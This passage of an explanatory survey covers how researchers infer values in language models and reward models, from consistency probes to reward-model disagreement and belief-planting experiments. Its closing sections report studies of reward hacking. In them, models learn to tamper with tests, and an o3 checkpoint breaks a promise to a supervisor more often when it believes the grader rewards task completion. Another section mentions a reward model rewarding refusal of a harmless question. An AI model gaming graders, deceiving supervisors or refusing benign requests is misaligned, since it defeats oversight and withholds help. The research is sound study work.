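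On this account, the value of an outcome is its value for its own sake plus the difference it makes to the expected value of other outcomes. For example, suppose Miriam gets vaccinated only because she doesn't want the flu. If she values having the flu at −100 and thinks vaccination cuts her risk from 20% to 5%, vaccination is worth −5 − (−20) = 15 to her. Someone who knew why she values vaccination could predict that she would also value other ways of avoiding the flu, even if she had never had a chance to choose them.

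These connections reduce the number of plausible interpretations, but they don't exclude the reversed one. If Miriam valued the flu at 100, vaccination would be worth −15, and the formula would still hold. She would still get vaccinated if her planner always chose the worst option. To rule this out, we must also assume that people usually pursue what they value. De Font-Reaulx makes that assumption and cites evidence from neuroscience that brains calculate expected value. That evidence is about people and doesn't automatically apply to a neural network.

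Another option is to look at how someone reaches a decision. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one pair of cards in Bob's hand could beat hers, but he is betting confidently. Two different calculations could lead her to stay in. If she wants to win the money, she estimates her chances from the cards and stays in if they are above 50%. If she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, she estimates her chances from his behaviour, which suggests he holds that pair, and stays in if they are below 50%. Reading Alice's program would reveal which calculation she is making only if the reader knew what its variables stood for.

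### Can consistency pick out the truth?

Researchers faced a similar problem when they looked for what language models know, as opposed to what they say. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to solve it with consistency alone. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A probe uses the model's activations to give each statement a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Without using any correct answers, training makes the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

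[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving every statement a probability of 0.5, so the right-hand term penalises low confidence, adding 0.25 to the loss in this case. The right-hand term isn't enough by itself either, because a probe could reduce it to zero by giving every statement a probability of 0. If the probe gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

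The method averaged 71.2% accuracy across five language models and ten sets of questions. Asking the models directly got 67.2%, and a probe trained on the correct answers got 83.7%. The loss doesn't determine whether a high number means "true" or "false", so Burns and colleagues reported whichever reading was more accurate.

They had argued that few features other than truth would satisfy these conditions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can. Let h be 1 if a question has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The two terms are then

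[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = (h − h)² = 0

min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

The second line holds because one of h and 1 − h is always 0. Suppose the feature is whether the question mentions an animal. The probe then answers "yes" to both "Are cats mammals?" and "Are cats fish?", and "no" to "Is Paris in France?". Its loss is still zero because the formula has no term that compares answers to different questions.

The proof shows that such probes can exist, but not that training will find them. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by using a 70-billion-parameter language model to classify film reviews as positive or negative. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of the probes detected the added word perfectly instead. In a more realistic test, they added a sentence giving the opinion of someone named Alice, and the probes predicted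 her opinion instead of the review's. The probes may have detected only whether two words in the prompt matched, which would give the same result without representing Alice's beliefs.

#### From truth to preferences

The consistency step also applies to values, with "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" replacing "yes" and "no". Any rule that gives the first statement probability h and the second 1 − h has no consistency penalty, even if it favours whichever response comes first in the alphabet. A Bradley–Terry reward model satisfies this condition whatever its scores.

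The step about confidence does not apply to preferences, because it requires h to be exactly 0 or 1, and a preference that holds 60% of the time can accurately describe someone who barely prefers A. Penalising that value would exaggerate weak preferences. Without the confidence term, even more interpretations pass the coherence check.

Truth also has logical structure that preferences lack. Suppose A is true and B is false, so "A and B" is false. If someone swaps every "true" and "false", "A and B" becomes true while A becomes false, but "A and B" can't be true unless A is. Burns and colleagues suggest using statements of this kind to tell which end of the probe's scale means "true". Reversing preferences creates no such contradiction, because if a set of preferences satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, the reversed set does too.

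### Using a pretrained model to judge coherence

Later work replaced the simple consistency rule with a much more demanding test. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, start with unlabelled examples and look for a set of labels that a pretrained language model finds mutually predictable. This means that the model can guess each label from all the others. The score for a set of labels D is

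U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

P(D) is the sum of the log probabilities the model assigns to each label given the others. I(D) counts contradictions, such as labelling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true. The weight α sets how much predictability counts relative to contradictions.

The search usually starts by labeling eight examples at random. It then picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and repairs any contradictions. If the score rises, it keeps the change. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, mostly early on, to avoid getting stuck.

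Predictability can favour a set of values over its opposite when both are logically consistent. One example uses four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. Labelling the pro-honesty and pro-correct-code claims true and the other two false creates no contradictions, and neither does the opposite labelling. But the pretrained model assigns the first labelling a higher probability because it has learned from human text what "harmless" means.

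The table compares models tuned on these labels with two alternatives, contrast-consistent search and models tuned on labels the researchers supplied. The supplied labels were correct answers in every row except helpfulness, where each label was one annotator's judgment of a pair.

| Task | Mutual predictability | Contrast-consistent search | Supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this mathematics solution correct? | 77.0% | 67.0% | 78.1% |
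| Is this answer true or a misconception? | 90.9% | 63.0% | 92.0% |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 53.0% | 65.5% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | not reported | 80.5% |

For helpfulness, the majority view of four people counted as the correct answer. The method predicted that view slightly better than training on individual annotators did. This is impressive, but it shows agreement with common opinion rather than with any particular person's values.

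Wen and colleagues also used the method to label 5,000 pairs of responses and trained a reward model on the result, starting from the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet. It scored 79% on the RewardBench benchmark. A reward model trained on the same number of high-quality human labels did better on average, particularly on difficult questions. They then trained a chat assistant with each reward model. The two assistants did equally well on average according to a third reward model, from Claude 4 Opus, but the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. These scores measure how well the assistants met the developer's existing standards, so they don't show that the two reward models had the same values.

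#### The reader who likes the sun

Wen and colleagues designed one test that the method was bound to fail. They imagined someone who prefers poems about the sun, and generated pairs of poems in which only one used the word "sun". The method had to label which poem this person preferred, but the researchers instructed it only to judge which poem was better, and it did no better than guessing.

The preference for poems that mention the sun is perfectly coherent and about as simple as a preference can be, since one word decides every comparison. The method missed it because the model's concept of a good poem doesn't involve the sun. Wen and colleagues conclude that their method can find only concepts already salient to the model, meaning ones it readily uses to interpret the task. A researcher who used the method to guess an unusual person's values would get the model's usual concept of quality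 instead.

Their other tests also suggest that the model's predictions mostly determine which labels the search produces. When they started the search with eight wrong labels instead of random ones, accuracy fell only moderately. If the labels had only needed to agree with each other, the wrong ones could have led to a set that was consistent but wrong. The rule against contradictions still mattered for helpfulness, because without it the search almost always gave every example the same label.

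### Coherence as a short description

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) explains why this can work. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the whole set. A more probable set needs fewer bits to describe, so on this definition the most coherent set is also the simplest. Wen and colleagues use a close variant, in which the model predicts each label from all the others instead of only from earlier ones.

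Suppose a model gives a 30% chance that someone has mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and a 17.5% chance that they have mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries. The first pair takes about 1.7 bits to encode and the second about 2.5, so mayonnaise on both is the more coherent answer, even though in the full example mustard is more popular than mayonnaise on burgers and ketchup is more popular than mayonnaise on fries.

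Qiu and colleagues prove that a guarantee on worst-case accuracy is strongest when the model's probabilities are as close as possible to those of the process that produces the correct answers. They stress that this doesn't make coherence the best method in practice. Their result also clarifies what Armstrong and Mindermann's choice of programming language involves, since a pretrained model acts as a language in which familiar human patterns have short descriptions. That helps with mathematics, where the correct answers are the same for everyone. But answers about values depend on whose values they are, and a model that predicts most people's preferences well may give the sun-lover's preferences a very long description.

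More coherence is not always better, even in mathematics. In an experiment with a 1-billion-parameter model, the search raised accuracy from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. But early versions of the search sometimes collapsed onto a narrow set of answers, and Qiu and colleagues suspect that it was finding coherent but wrong answers. They made the search more stable by drawing half the answers from the original model.

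Qiu and colleagues compare the search to reflective equilibrium, a method in moral philosophy in which someone revises their principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two agree. Philosophers dispute whether people who start with different judgments would reach the same views. If they wouldn't, coherence could improve each person's views without showing whose values are right.

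### When another feature stands out more

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct recent test. It covered several methods, including contrast-consistent search and a method related to Wen and colleagues' that needs less computation and repeatedly uses a model's own labels as examples. One dataset contained political statements whose accuracy was unrelated to whether they leaned left or right. When the prompt was about accuracy, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. With online comments, they tended to detect toxicity even when the prompt was about something else, such as sexual content.

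Another dataset mixed mathematics solutions with political claims about what ought to happen. Ideally, a method would give confident scores to the mathematics and middling scores to the political claims, which have no agreed answer. No method did this reliably. Combining several methods, or adding training on easy questions with known answers, helped only partly.

A developer who labels comparisons by choosing the most coherent set of labels could train a reward model to favour one side of a political dispute, even though no annotator chose that side. The labels could still be free of contradictions and easy to predict from one another, so the developer would need to compare them with the judgments of people who disagree to notice the problem.

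## Do reward models trained on the same data learn the same values?

Reward models trained on the same comparisons don't always learn the same values. They usually perform about equally well on responses like those in the training data, but they can rank other responses differently. An earlier section showed that many reward functions can fit the same data. Experiments show that ordinary training does produce different ones, partly because developers start with different language models.

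### Equal accuracy, different favourites

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five copies of Google's T5 language model at each of three sizes. The copies differed only in their random seed, which set the network's starting values and the sample of text it learned from. For each of three tasks, they then trained five reward models from each copy, again changing only the seed, which gave them 25 reward models of each size per task. The tasks included judging summaries of Reddit posts and judging an assistant's replies.

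On held-out examples from the same datasets, the 25 models were about equally accurate. The largest averaged 71.4% on summaries and 69.2% on assistant replies, with standard deviations below one percentage point. But equally accurate models can be wrong on different pairs, so two models that are each wrong on 30% of pairs could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 60% of them.

Eisenstein and colleagues then had each reward model pick the best of several new responses. With 16 to choose from, two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different responses more than half the time. Random picks would differ about 94% of the time. Some of the 16 were probably about equally good, so different picks don't always mean that the models have different priorities.

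Another result is harder to explain by near-ties. Reward models gave another reward model's favourite response significantly lower scores if they came from a different pretraining run than if they came from the same one, and using larger models did not close this gap. So models from the same run shared preferences that the others lacked. When the researchers trained a language model on one reward model's scores, the reward models agreed less about its outputs, and models from different runs agreed least.

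The comparisons therefore left some questions open, and chance differences in pretraining helped determine the answers. These differences look more like quirks than competing sets of values, because all five copies learned from samples of the same text collection.

### Ten scoring heads on one base

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) measured disagreement among ten reward models trained on the same data with the same settings. The models' scores varied widely even for a correct answer about who created Superman.

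However, the ten models shared one base network. Banerjee and colleagues first trained one reward model on about 50,000 comparisons, using a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters as the base. They then froze the base, attached nine more scoring heads and trained only the heads. Each head is a list of 2,048 weights that turns the base's final activations into a score, so the ten models differed in only 20,480 weights.

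Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan's *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* gives figures for this design, with scores on a scale of 1 to 20. The last column shows the variance of the accepted response's score minus the rejected response's score. The subtraction removes any constant that a head adds to both scores.

| Type of prompt | Median variance of the accepted response's score | Median variance of the gap |
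|---|---|---|
| Chat | 3.81 | 1.38 |
| Hard chat | 4.53 | 0.24 |
| Safety | 5.14 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning | 4.44 | 0.01 |

Most of the disagreement between heads disappears when their scores are used to compare two responses, and the rest may not change which response ranks higher. If the accepted response scores 5 points higher on average across heads, with a standard deviation of 1.2 (the square root of 1.38), a head would almost never reverse the order.

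Much of the remaining spread may be left over from the heads' starting values, though Banerjee and colleagues interpret it as a real difference in learned preferences. With the base frozen, the Bradley–Terry penalty is a convex function of a head's weights, so it has no separate low points. Heads trained for long enough on the same pairs should therefore make nearly the same comparisons, but these heads trained for only half a pass through the data. The experiment also can't show how much ten separately trained networks would differ, because all ten heads used the same features.

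### "Love" for Gemma, "Freedom" for Llama

The choice of base model has a more systematic effect. Christian and colleagues studied ten leading open reward models, four built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3 family. They used the models to score one-word answers to 54 versions of a question, 27 asking for the best thing and 27 for the worst. The versions varied the adjective, the scope (such as "ever" or "in the world") and the wording of the request for a single word.

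The answers came from word lists that psychologists had validated for measuring values in text. One list covers agency, which concerns individual goals ("success", "skills"), and communion, which concerns relationships ("love", "friends"). For each model and prompt, the researchers calculated the median rank of the words in each category.

On the question about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed on the question about the worst thing. The group averages differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d). If the ranks follow bell curves, a random rank from the higher group would be higher than one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

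The contrast was clearer among the ten highest-scoring tokens. For Gemma-based models, an average of five concerned communion and none concerned agency. For Llama-based models, an average of 3.7 concerned communion and 2.3 concerned agency. The contrast was sharper still between the two models described earlier, which came from one developer and had learned from the same preference data. The one that favoured "Love" was based on Gemma, and the one that favoured "Freedom" was based on Llama.

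All of these models rank their answers without cycles, so a transitivity test can't show which of them has the intended values. Stricter coherence checks don't help much either, because the difference between the two groups held up across rewordings and reversed when the question was reversed, as expected if each group's scores reflected a consistent set of priorities. A developer who wanted a model to put relationships before achievement would still have to look at what each model ranked highest.

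A second list, of words about moral concerns, gave messier results. On positive questions, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. On negative questions, only the difference for care clearly reversed. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity stayed the same, which suggests that the models may have ranked some words higher regardless of the question.

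### Tracing the difference to the base

The ten models varied in developer, data and size, so Christian and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the underlying language models. They found it in the probabilities that a small Gemma and a small Llama gave to the same words, in both the pretrained and the assistant versions.

They also expressed the difference between two language models as a reward. Solving the earlier formula for ideal training for the reward gives

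r(x, y) = β · log(π₂(y|x) / π₁(y|x)) + c(x)

Here π₁ is the starting model, π₂ is the trained one, and c(x) is a number that depends only on the prompt. The algebra also works for two models even if neither was trained from the other, as long as both give every response a nonzero probability. A researcher can therefore calculate a reward that would turn Gemma into Llama.

To compare how likely Gemma and Llama are to give an answer, Christian and colleagues took the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities and multiplied it by their average. Without the multiplication, a junk token that neither model would ever produce can outscore a real answer. Suppose Gemma answers "Freedom" 10% of the time and Llama 40%. The logarithm is about 1.4, while a junk token with a probability of one in a trillion under Gemma and one in a million under Llama gets 13.8. Multiplying by the average probability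 changes these scores to 0.35 for "Freedom" and less than 0.00001 for the junk token. To check the measure, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience", and those ten words received the highest scores.

An implicit reward comparing Gemma 2 2B with Llama 3.2 3B ranked "Freedom" first among their 85,517 shared tokens and "Love" second to last, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, and the gap generally grew with model size. The implicit reward describes how the models' answers differ, but it doesn't show why. Gemma may favour "Love" only because that is the most common answer in its training text.

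### Retraining with the same comparisons

Christian and colleagues tested whether the base model causes the difference by training reward models from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B with identical data and settings. They used either about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset or between 13,000 and 106,000 from the Unified Feedback dataset.

With the Skywork data, the gap between the models was widest at the start. It narrowed as the Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and the Llama-based model raised its scores for communion words such as "families". It stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. The source of the data made little difference, but the amount mattered, and reducing the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and its gap from the Llama-based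 model remained even with 106,000 comparisons.

Reward models that another group trained on more than 630,000 comparisons still showed a large gap. But that group's method deliberately preserved the base model's ability to generate text, and it may have preserved the base model's leanings too. For their own reward models, Christian and colleagues trained a small add-on to each network instead of all its weights, so full training might close the gap sooner.

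The base model probably matters so much here because ordinary preference data rarely include a choice between love and freedom. Training on them therefore does little to change how the two words rank, and the base model's ranking partly survives. Data that address a question directly can change the answer quickly. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, training on 1,000 pairs gave reward models a preference for harmful answers that carried over to open-ended general questions. A control group trained on a benign preference showed no such transfer.

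Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, found that the base model had a similar effect in language models. They trained eight models, one for each combination of two base models, two feedback datasets and two training methods. The models chose what someone would say about, for example, a friend's disappointing cake. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much weight each model gave to being informative, being kind and projecting a particular balance of the two. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training, and the base model seemed to affect them more than the dataset or training method did.

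How much the base model affects a reward model's abilities depends on the subject. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) also varied the base and the data. The base mattered most in mathematics, where reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat some built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models. The data had a clearer effect in other subjects. One dataset helped more with factual accuracy and another with safety.

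### How much a one-word answer can measure

Researchers can score every possible one-word answer, so they know which one scores highest. Christian and colleagues note that earlier searches for high-scoring responses of several tokens found similar patterns. But people rarely want one-word answers, and reward models learn mostly from longer ones.

Suppose a user asks whether to take a job abroad or stay near their ageing parents. A reply can favour independence or family, but the reward model's score will also depend on how accurate, tactful and thorough the reply is. The model's preference between "Love" and "Freedom" might not affect how it ranks two such replies, or it might determine the ranking when they are otherwise equal.

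A more direct test would use pairs of full replies that match in length and quality but give different advice. If Gemma-based models favoured advice to stay near family more often than Llama-based models trained on the same data, the preference found in the one-word results would matter in ordinary use. Christian and colleagues expect the bias to affect language models trained on these scores, but they infer this from the highest-scoring words and did not train any such models.

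There is evidence that the base model matters for full responses. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train a language model. The results were much worse when the reward model and the language model came from different base models, even if the reward model had a high benchmark score. They measured performance on tests of ability, so the result doesn't show which values the reward models had.

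Reward models with similar benchmark scores can also differ in social bias. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) found that, among leading reward models, benchmark rank predicted accuracy on social questions with known answers, but not gender or occupational bias. The study compared existing models, so it can't separate the effect of the base model from that of the training data.

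### When reward models agree

If two reward models rank a pair of responses in opposite orders, at most one of them matches the intended ranking. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) gives an example in which the mistake is obvious. A reward model for harmlessness rewarded a language model for refusing to answer "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?", while another reward model, kept out of training, penalised the refusal. When reward models disagree about "Love" and "Freedom", nobody can say which is wrong without first deciding which values a reward model should have.

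Agreement between reward models is harder to interpret than disagreement, because their mistakes may share a cause. Suppose each of five reward models has a 20% chance of overrating a certain kind of bad response. All five will overrate it only about 3 times in 10,000 if their mistakes are independent, but 20% of the time if one common cause produces all the mistakes.

Eisenstein and colleagues used single reward models and combinations of five to pick summaries, then used a larger reward model to judge the picks against summaries from the original language model. With the largest models they combined, picks based on the average score of five models from different pretraining runs won 90% of the comparisons, compared with 87.3% for five models from the same run and 85.3% for a single model. Different pretraining therefore made the combined score more reliable, although the judge was trained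 on the same preference data and may have shared some of the errors.

The five models also made some of the same mistakes. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected assistant replies in the training data contained lists. After the language model was trained on the average score, about half of its replies did, and three of the five reward models produced much the same result when used alone. Summaries doubled in length, although the preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models that disagree about borderline cases can still make the same errors on responses very different from their training data.

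Shared data can also lead reward models to learn the same wrong values. In an earlier example, every training pair compared an accurate response that agreed with the user to an inaccurate one that did not. If agreement is easier for a network to detect than accuracy, every reward model trained on those pairs might learn to reward agreement. When the user was wrong, they would then all score flattery above correction, and averaging their scores would produce the same ranking.

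Agreement would be stronger evidence if the reward models were built on different base models and trained on different annotators' choices. If Gemma-based, Llama-based and Qwen-based models all ranked the same advice highest, the biases of one base model could not explain it. But a habit shared by the annotators, such as choosing longer answers, still could.

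## Can changing beliefs or circumstances separate rival interpretations?

When two interpretations explain the same choices, a researcher can try to create a case in which they predict different ones. An earlier section described two annotators who choose identically. One values agreement with the user three times as much as accuracy. The other cares only about accuracy, but can't check the facts and finds agreeable responses more believable.

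Suppose a researcher labels each response as correct or incorrect before the annotators compare them. The annotator who cares only about accuracy now expects 4 points from a correct response that contradicts the user and none from an incorrect one that agrees, so they pick the correct one about 98% of the time. The annotator who values agreement still picks the correct one only 27% of the time.

The labels reveal a difference in values that no coherence check could find. But the researcher has to assume that the annotators believe the labels, and that seeing them doesn't change what the annotators care about. The studies below all depend on similar, though not identical, assumptions.

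### Choosing the environment

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how much a researcher can learn about an agent's rewards by watching it in several environments instead of one. Their agent moves between states, earns a fixed reward for arriving in each, and always acts optimally. In one example, it takes the shortest path through a maze to a square x, wherever it starts. The only reward may be at x, or there may also be a smaller one at another square, y, that the agent collects when y is on the way. Moving the walls separates these explanations. In one new maze, the agent's route shows that y is rewarding. In another, the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which helps show how much smaller y's reward is.

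No experiment can reveal a positive rescaling of the rewards or a constant added to all of them, but Amin and Singh argue that these differences are harmless.

A researcher who can build any environment needs few experiments to learn everything else. The procedure starts by pairing up the states. In each state, one action keeps the agent there and the other moves it to the paired state, so the agent's choice shows which of the two it prefers. A single experiment compares all the pairs and halves the candidates for the best state. With 1,000 states, it takes about ten experiments to find the best state and about ten more to find the worst.

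In every other state, the researcher then offers a choice between staying and a gamble that leads to either the best state or the worst. If the agent is indifferent when the chance of the best state is 70%, the state is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each experiment halves the range of possible values for every state at once, so ten more experiments determine all the values to within about a thousandth. In general, the number of experiments grows with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error.

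Real researchers have less freedom, and may only be able to add or remove walls in a maze. For that case, Amin and Singh suggest always choosing the maze that is guaranteed to rule out the most candidate rewards, whatever the agent does in it. They prove that this rule needs only slightly more experiments than the best possible strategy. They also simulated an agent on a 10-by-10 grid where one square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. Even the best of the many single-maze analyses they tried was off by more than 5 points, on average, on the square it got most wrong.

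In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) also let the researcher add known rewards. Suppose a person can stay in a state or leave for another worth 0 points. If they stay when the penalty for staying is 2 points but leave when it is 3, they value the state at between 2 and 3 points. The known penalty fixes the scale of the rewards, so only the arbitrary additive constant is left undetermined.

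This guarantee disappears when the researcher can't choose the tasks. If the same task keeps coming up, watching it again reveals nothing new about the reward. For this case, Amin and colleagues prove that an assistant that learns from a person's corrections will make only a limited number of serious mistakes, even if an adversary picks the tasks. A system can therefore learn to behave well without anyone identifying the reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, cites a related 2022 proof that a learned reward will carry over to new environments, even if the data don't fully identify it, provided that the effects of actions vary enough between the environments in the data.

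Amin and Singh avoid the problem of potential shaping by assuming that a reward depends only on the state the agent reaches. If rewards can also depend on the state the agent leaves, as the delivery robot's shaped rewards did, new environments won't reveal the shaping.

The assumption that the agent acts optimally matters even more, because without it new environments can't rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed explanation. Even under that assumption, they can't rule out an agent that wants nothing, since such an agent might do anything.

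### Asking for the belief

Researchers can also try to separate beliefs from values by asking a model to state its beliefs. Yamin, Tang and colleagues did this in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* with DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning. The models, all since replaced by newer ones, assessed descriptions of patients for heart disease, diabetes, and conditions linked to fever or crying in children.

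A model gave the probability that a patient had the condition in one conversation. In another, it read the same description and either made a diagnosis or deferred. Yamin and colleagues then estimated the penalties for a missed disease, a false alarm and a deferral that best explained the decisions, given the stated probabilities.

The case without deferral shows why the probabilities are needed. Let p be the probability of disease, c_FN the cost of missing it (a false negative) and c_FP the cost of a false alarm (a false positive). Correct diagnoses cost nothing. Saying "no disease" then has an expected cost of p × c_FN, and saying "disease" has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP. The model should diagnose disease when

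(1 − p) × c_FP < p × c_FN, which means p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If missing a disease is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for diagnosing it is a 20% risk. Suppose a model diagnoses disease in a patient whose true risk is 20%. If the model also estimates the risk at 20%, it must weight a miss at least four times as heavily as a false alarm. If it estimates the risk at 60%, it could weight a miss only two-thirds as heavily as a false alarm. We can't tell from the diagnosis alone whether the model gives misses a high weight or overestimates the risk.

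If the penalty is 4 for a miss, 1 for a false alarm and a fixed 0.5 for deferring, the model should output "no disease" when the probability of disease is below 12.5%, defer when it is between 12.5% and 50%, and diagnose disease when it is above 50%.

Real decisions don't switch so sharply, so Yamin and colleagues used a formula that extends Bradley–Terry to three options and makes lower-cost decisions more likely. They report only ratios of costs, because larger costs with more noise would explain the decisions equally well. They also assume that a correct diagnosis has zero cost. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that decisions of this kind identify a reward only after the researcher adds a restriction, such as fixing the reward of one action in every situation.

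The table shows how often a model's decision had the lowest expected loss, given its stated probability and a set of losses for the possible outcomes. For the last column, the researchers included the model's earlier probability in the prompt and refitted the losses.

| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs, with its own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
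| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The models described their own priorities badly, often exaggerating how much worse a miss was than a false alarm. The comparison favours the fitted costs, because the researchers chose them to match these decisions. A high score can also reveal little about how a model weighs misses against false alarms. In some settings the models deferred on nearly every patient, and a model that always defers would score 100% with a deferral cost of zero, however it weighed the two errors.

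Predicting the effect of an intervention is a harder test. Yamin and colleagues told the models which costs to use and calculated how much the total cost of their errors would fall if they adopted those costs and kept the same beliefs. The predicted and actual reductions correlated at 0.56. When the researchers instead used costs fitted to the decisions made after the instruction, the correlation rose to 0.91. The second calculation uses the decisions it is meant to explain, so it isn't a forecast, but it suggests that the first prediction fell short mainly because the models only partly adopted the costs.

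Changing the beliefs worked less well. When the researchers put the true probability in the prompt, the reductions they predicted by holding the costs fixed had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual reductions. Allowing the costs to change raised the correlation to 0.75. The models became more decisive, as if deferring now cost more. The fitted costs also changed substantially when the prompt contained only the model's own earlier estimate, which gave it no new information about the patient. Perhaps a number in the prompt changes how a model weighs errors, or perhaps the model's original decisions didn't depend on the probability it had stated.

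The second possibility threatens the method, which assumes that a model acts on the probability it states. Yamin and colleagues checked this by adding random errors that shifted the probabilities by about 10% on average, and the typical cost ratio changed by no more than 2.5%. But systematic errors are the main danger. If a model always acted on odds of disease twice as high as the odds it stated, then in the case without deferral, the fitted cost of a miss relative to a false alarm would be twice the model's actual ratio, yet the fitted costs would match its decisions perfectly.

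### Planting opposite beliefs

A researcher can avoid relying on a model's stated beliefs by changing what it believes and watching its behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to distinguish a model that aims to do what its users or developers want from one that aims to do whatever its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's work. In training, both goals produce the same outputs as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

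The researchers trained a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and style guides describing a world where the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another. In one case the styles were list comprehensions and for-loops, two equally correct ways to build a list in the programming language Python. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents described what each party wanted but not how AI models behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. Both copies then wrote code for prompts that didn't mention the preferences.

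A model that always writes list comprehensions will show no difference between the two copies, so its usual coding style doesn't affect the result. The contrast also fixes a problem with an earlier version of the test, whose documents gave only one party's preference. One model had learned to please OpenAI's leadership. After training on documents in which EU law required list comprehensions, it reasoned that the leadership would want to comply, and started using them.

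Højmark and colleagues measure the difference between the copies in log-odds:

gap = logit(share using the style when the grader prefers it) − logit(share using it when the other party prefers it)

Here logit(p) is ln(p / (1 − p)). If 80% of programs use list comprehensions when the grader prefers them and 30% do when users prefer them, the gap is 1.39 − (−0.85), or about 2.2. A positive gap means the model's programs follow the grader's preference more than the users'.

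#### Testing models with known goals

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. The method correctly identified each version's goal on short Python tasks. For the version trained to please the grader, swapping the grader's and users' preferences changed the share of list comprehensions by 81 percentage points.

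On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training, because the original model already favoured the grader and the training had moved it towards users. That is plausible, but a researcher who didn't know the model's history would have concluded that it favoured the grader, and on those tasks perhaps it did. The method therefore seems safer for comparing versions of a model than for determining which party a single version favours.

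Two such comparisons gave clear results. Redwood Research had trained models on coding tasks in a way that taught them to pass by tampering with the tests. On short Python tasks, this training raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Højmark and colleagues also tested four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew during the run, while gaps between the other parties changed much less.

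They then replaced coding style with honesty. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that wants honesty, or the reverse. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a file-editing tool, which it then needed to finish its work. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
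|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. It showed a similar pattern in a test where it was asked to falsify safety records. Checking one copy for consistency would not have revealed this dependence, because a copy that nearly always keeps its promises looks the same whether it values honesty or approval.

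#### Other explanations

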